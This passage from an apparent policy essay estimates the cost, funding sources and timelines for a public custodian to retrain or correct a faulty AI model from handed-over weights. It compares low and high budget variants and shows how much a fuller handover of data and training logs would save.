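Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how many tasks such a model needs, so this case has a low variant, with 20,000 purchased tasks, and a high variant, with 500,000. The low figure is smaller than the number of tasks DeepSeek used for coding alone in V3.2. It could work only if free public tasks covered most of mathematics and coding, leaving the money for office work and other areas where few free tasks are available.

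Buying 20,000 tasks at market prices of $200 to $2,000 each would cost $4 million to $40 million. Buying half a million at $2,000 each would cost $1 billion. Mechanize estimates that using a task once in RL costs $480, so using every task once would cost $9.6 million for the smaller set and $240 million for the larger one.

Trial runs reuse the same tasks, so the budget counts the purchase price once and adds $480 for every pass. Mechanize's $2,400 per task already includes repeated passes, so adding it would count them twice. The low variant below assumes that compute for the whole effort costs four times as much as the final pass, which might be true for an outsider that could skip most of the search for good settings. The high variant uses Olmo 3's multiple of 13.

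| Item | Low variant | High variant |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $4–40 million | $1,000 million |
| RL computing, including trials | 4 × $9.6 million = $38 million | 13 × $240 million = $3,120 million |
| Human data (assumed) | 500,000 comparisons at $20, $10 million | 500,000 expert answers at $200, $100 million |
| Staff (assumed) | 100 people for a year, $50 million | 300 people for two years, $300 million |
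| **Total** | **$102–138 million** | **$4.5 billion** |

The formula gives a similar price for one pass, $7.9 million instead of $9.6 million, at 5% utilisation and $2.74 an hour. With 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at each task, 20,000 tasks produce 640 billion tokens. Each token takes eight operations per active parameter, two to write it and six to train on it. I assume 100 billion active parameters, which is a guess because the leading closed laboratories don't publish the number. The high variant would produce 16 trillion tokens in one pass, slightly more than Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2.

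The table below changes one assumption at a time. For the low variant, it starts from the total with tasks at $2,000 each.

| Change | Low variant | High variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | $138 million | $4.5 billion |
| Tasks cost $200 each | $102 million | $3.6 billion |
| The other variant's development multiple | $225 million | $2.4 billion |
| One pass costs $8 per task instead of $480 | $101 million | $1.5 billion |
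| Staff costs double | $188 million | $4.8 billion |

The low variant depends most on the development multiple, and the high variant on the cost of an RL pass. The $8 figure assumes shorter attempts in smaller groups. Long office jobs would cost more, so the high variant is probably between $1.5 billion and $4.5 billion. The number of tasks is even less certain than their price, and it accounts for most of the gap between the two variants.

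Neither variant pays for restoring the original's character in detail, because the human data would follow the custodian's guidelines.

### Who could afford it

Public money for AI safety is small compared with what the laboratories spend. In 2023 the British government set up its AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, with £100 million, or about $130 million at $1.30 to the pound. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to an open-model project that the Allen Institute leads with several universities.

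Either could pay for Case A. A consortium with $30 million a year could even rediscover the recipe with a little over a third of one year's budget. Case B would take nearly all of the American project's five-year funding at 20% utilisation, and several times that amount at 5%. The low variant of Case C would use most or all of the British taskforce's starting budget on a single model.

Some public bodies have processors as well as money. Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips roughly comparable to H100s. If it did nothing else, it could provide Case A's 221,184 GPU-hours in less than two days. Rediscovering the recipe would take 1.78 million GPU-hours, or two weeks. Case B would take almost a year at 20% utilisation and nearly four years at 5%. National machines have long queues of other users, so a government would have to decide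 in advance that retraining a faulty model could displace them.

At 20% utilisation, Case B would cost about as much as MiniMax spent on all its research computing in a year, and about two-thirds of what Z.ai spent. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI's research computing will cost around $19 billion in 2026, and Case C's high variant would cost about a quarter of that in total. A large technology company that acquired a failed laboratory could pay for this, but a regulator could do it only if the law made the developer pay for the correction, as environmental law often does with polluters.

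### How long it would take

Two intervals give a rough idea of the time involved. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 about ten months later. That interval includes building a new base model, which a custodian would not have to do. Base training took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter version. But the institute already had data, software and staff from earlier models. Cursor needed only about two months to go from Composer 2 to 2.5, because it was improving a pipeline that already worked on the same base.

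A custodian's first attempt would probably take longer than Cursor's update. For Case A, a plausible schedule is:

| Step | Weeks (assumed, except the final runs) |
|---|---|
| Loading the weights and checking formats and software | 2–4 |
| Trial runs and choosing tasks of the right difficulty | 4–6 |
| Final runs, without or with the 21-day extension | 1.5–4.5 |
| Acceptance tests and a limited release | 3–4 |
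| **Total** | **10.5–18.5** |

The work would take two and a half to four and a half months if the recipe works and the first final run passes its tests. Rediscovering the recipe could take most of a year.

For Case B, the main run alone would take more than six months on 10,000 H100s at 20% utilisation. A new team would probably need at least a year in total, including time to build the software and simulated product. Case C would take one to two years with the staffing assumed above, and it might take longer because a custodian would have to hire people while commissioning tasks. By then, users might have moved to newer models.

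Rebuilding would take too long to serve as an emergency measure. Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day and one in 10,000 has a dangerous fault. If it stays in use, it will give about 120,000 faulty answers in four months and 300,000 in ten. The custodian would have to do something else first, such as withdrawing the model, going back to an earlier version or blocking the requests that trigger the fault. It could also train the finished weights on examples chosen to correct the fault, which might take days. Each option has drawbacks. Withdrawal would interrupt everyone who depends on the assistant, and a filter works only if somebody knows what to block.

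Much of the delay comes from starting from scratch, so a government could reduce it by maintaining a small standing team. Employing fifteen people and running 256 H100s all year would cost about $14 million. The team could rehearse on open base models, maintain the software and arrange in advance for vendors to supply tasks. When a real case came, the team would be closer to Cursor's position in March 2026 than to that of a new organisation. It would still have to rent a far larger cluster for anything beyond Case A.

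### What a fuller handover would save

All these budgets assume that the custodian receives little more than weights. If a court or regulator could also make the developer hand over its data, environments, graders, settings and training logs, the custodian would not have to buy or rediscover them. For Case C, the next table assumes that these materials reduce computing to twice the cost of the final pass and halve the staff time needed. For Case A, it assumes that the records let the custodian follow the recipe directly.

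| Case | Weights only | With data, environments and logs |
|---|---|---|
| A, recipe not published | $11.1 million | $1.6 million |
| C, low variant | $102–138 million | $44 million |
| C, high variant | $4.5 billion | $630 million |

In the high variant, the billion dollars' worth of tasks accounts for only about a quarter of the saving. Most of the saving comes from the records of what did and didn't work, because they reduce the number of expensive trial runs. If vendors' contracts kept half the tasks out of the handover, replacing them would add $500 million to the cost.

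Case B would change less, because its cost is mostly one very long run, and knowing the right settings doesn't make the run shorter. If Cursor's 85% includes a lot of experimentation, a custodian with the logs could skip much of it and save more, but Cursor has not disclosed how much of the 85% was experimentation.

The developer's smaller models belong on the list too. A custodian that received a 7-billion-parameter relative of the main model, trained on the same data, could run its experiments at about a fifth of the cost per token in Case A. The difference in size, and so the saving, could be greater for a frontier model.

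A full handover would shorten the work as well. In Case A, it could cut the ten months of rediscovery to about the length of the schedule above, and working software might remove several more weeks. In Case C, the custodian would not have to wait for vendors to build hundreds of thousands of tasks. It would still need the processors and time for its people to learn an unfamiliar system, so even with a complete archive it would be months away from a finished model.
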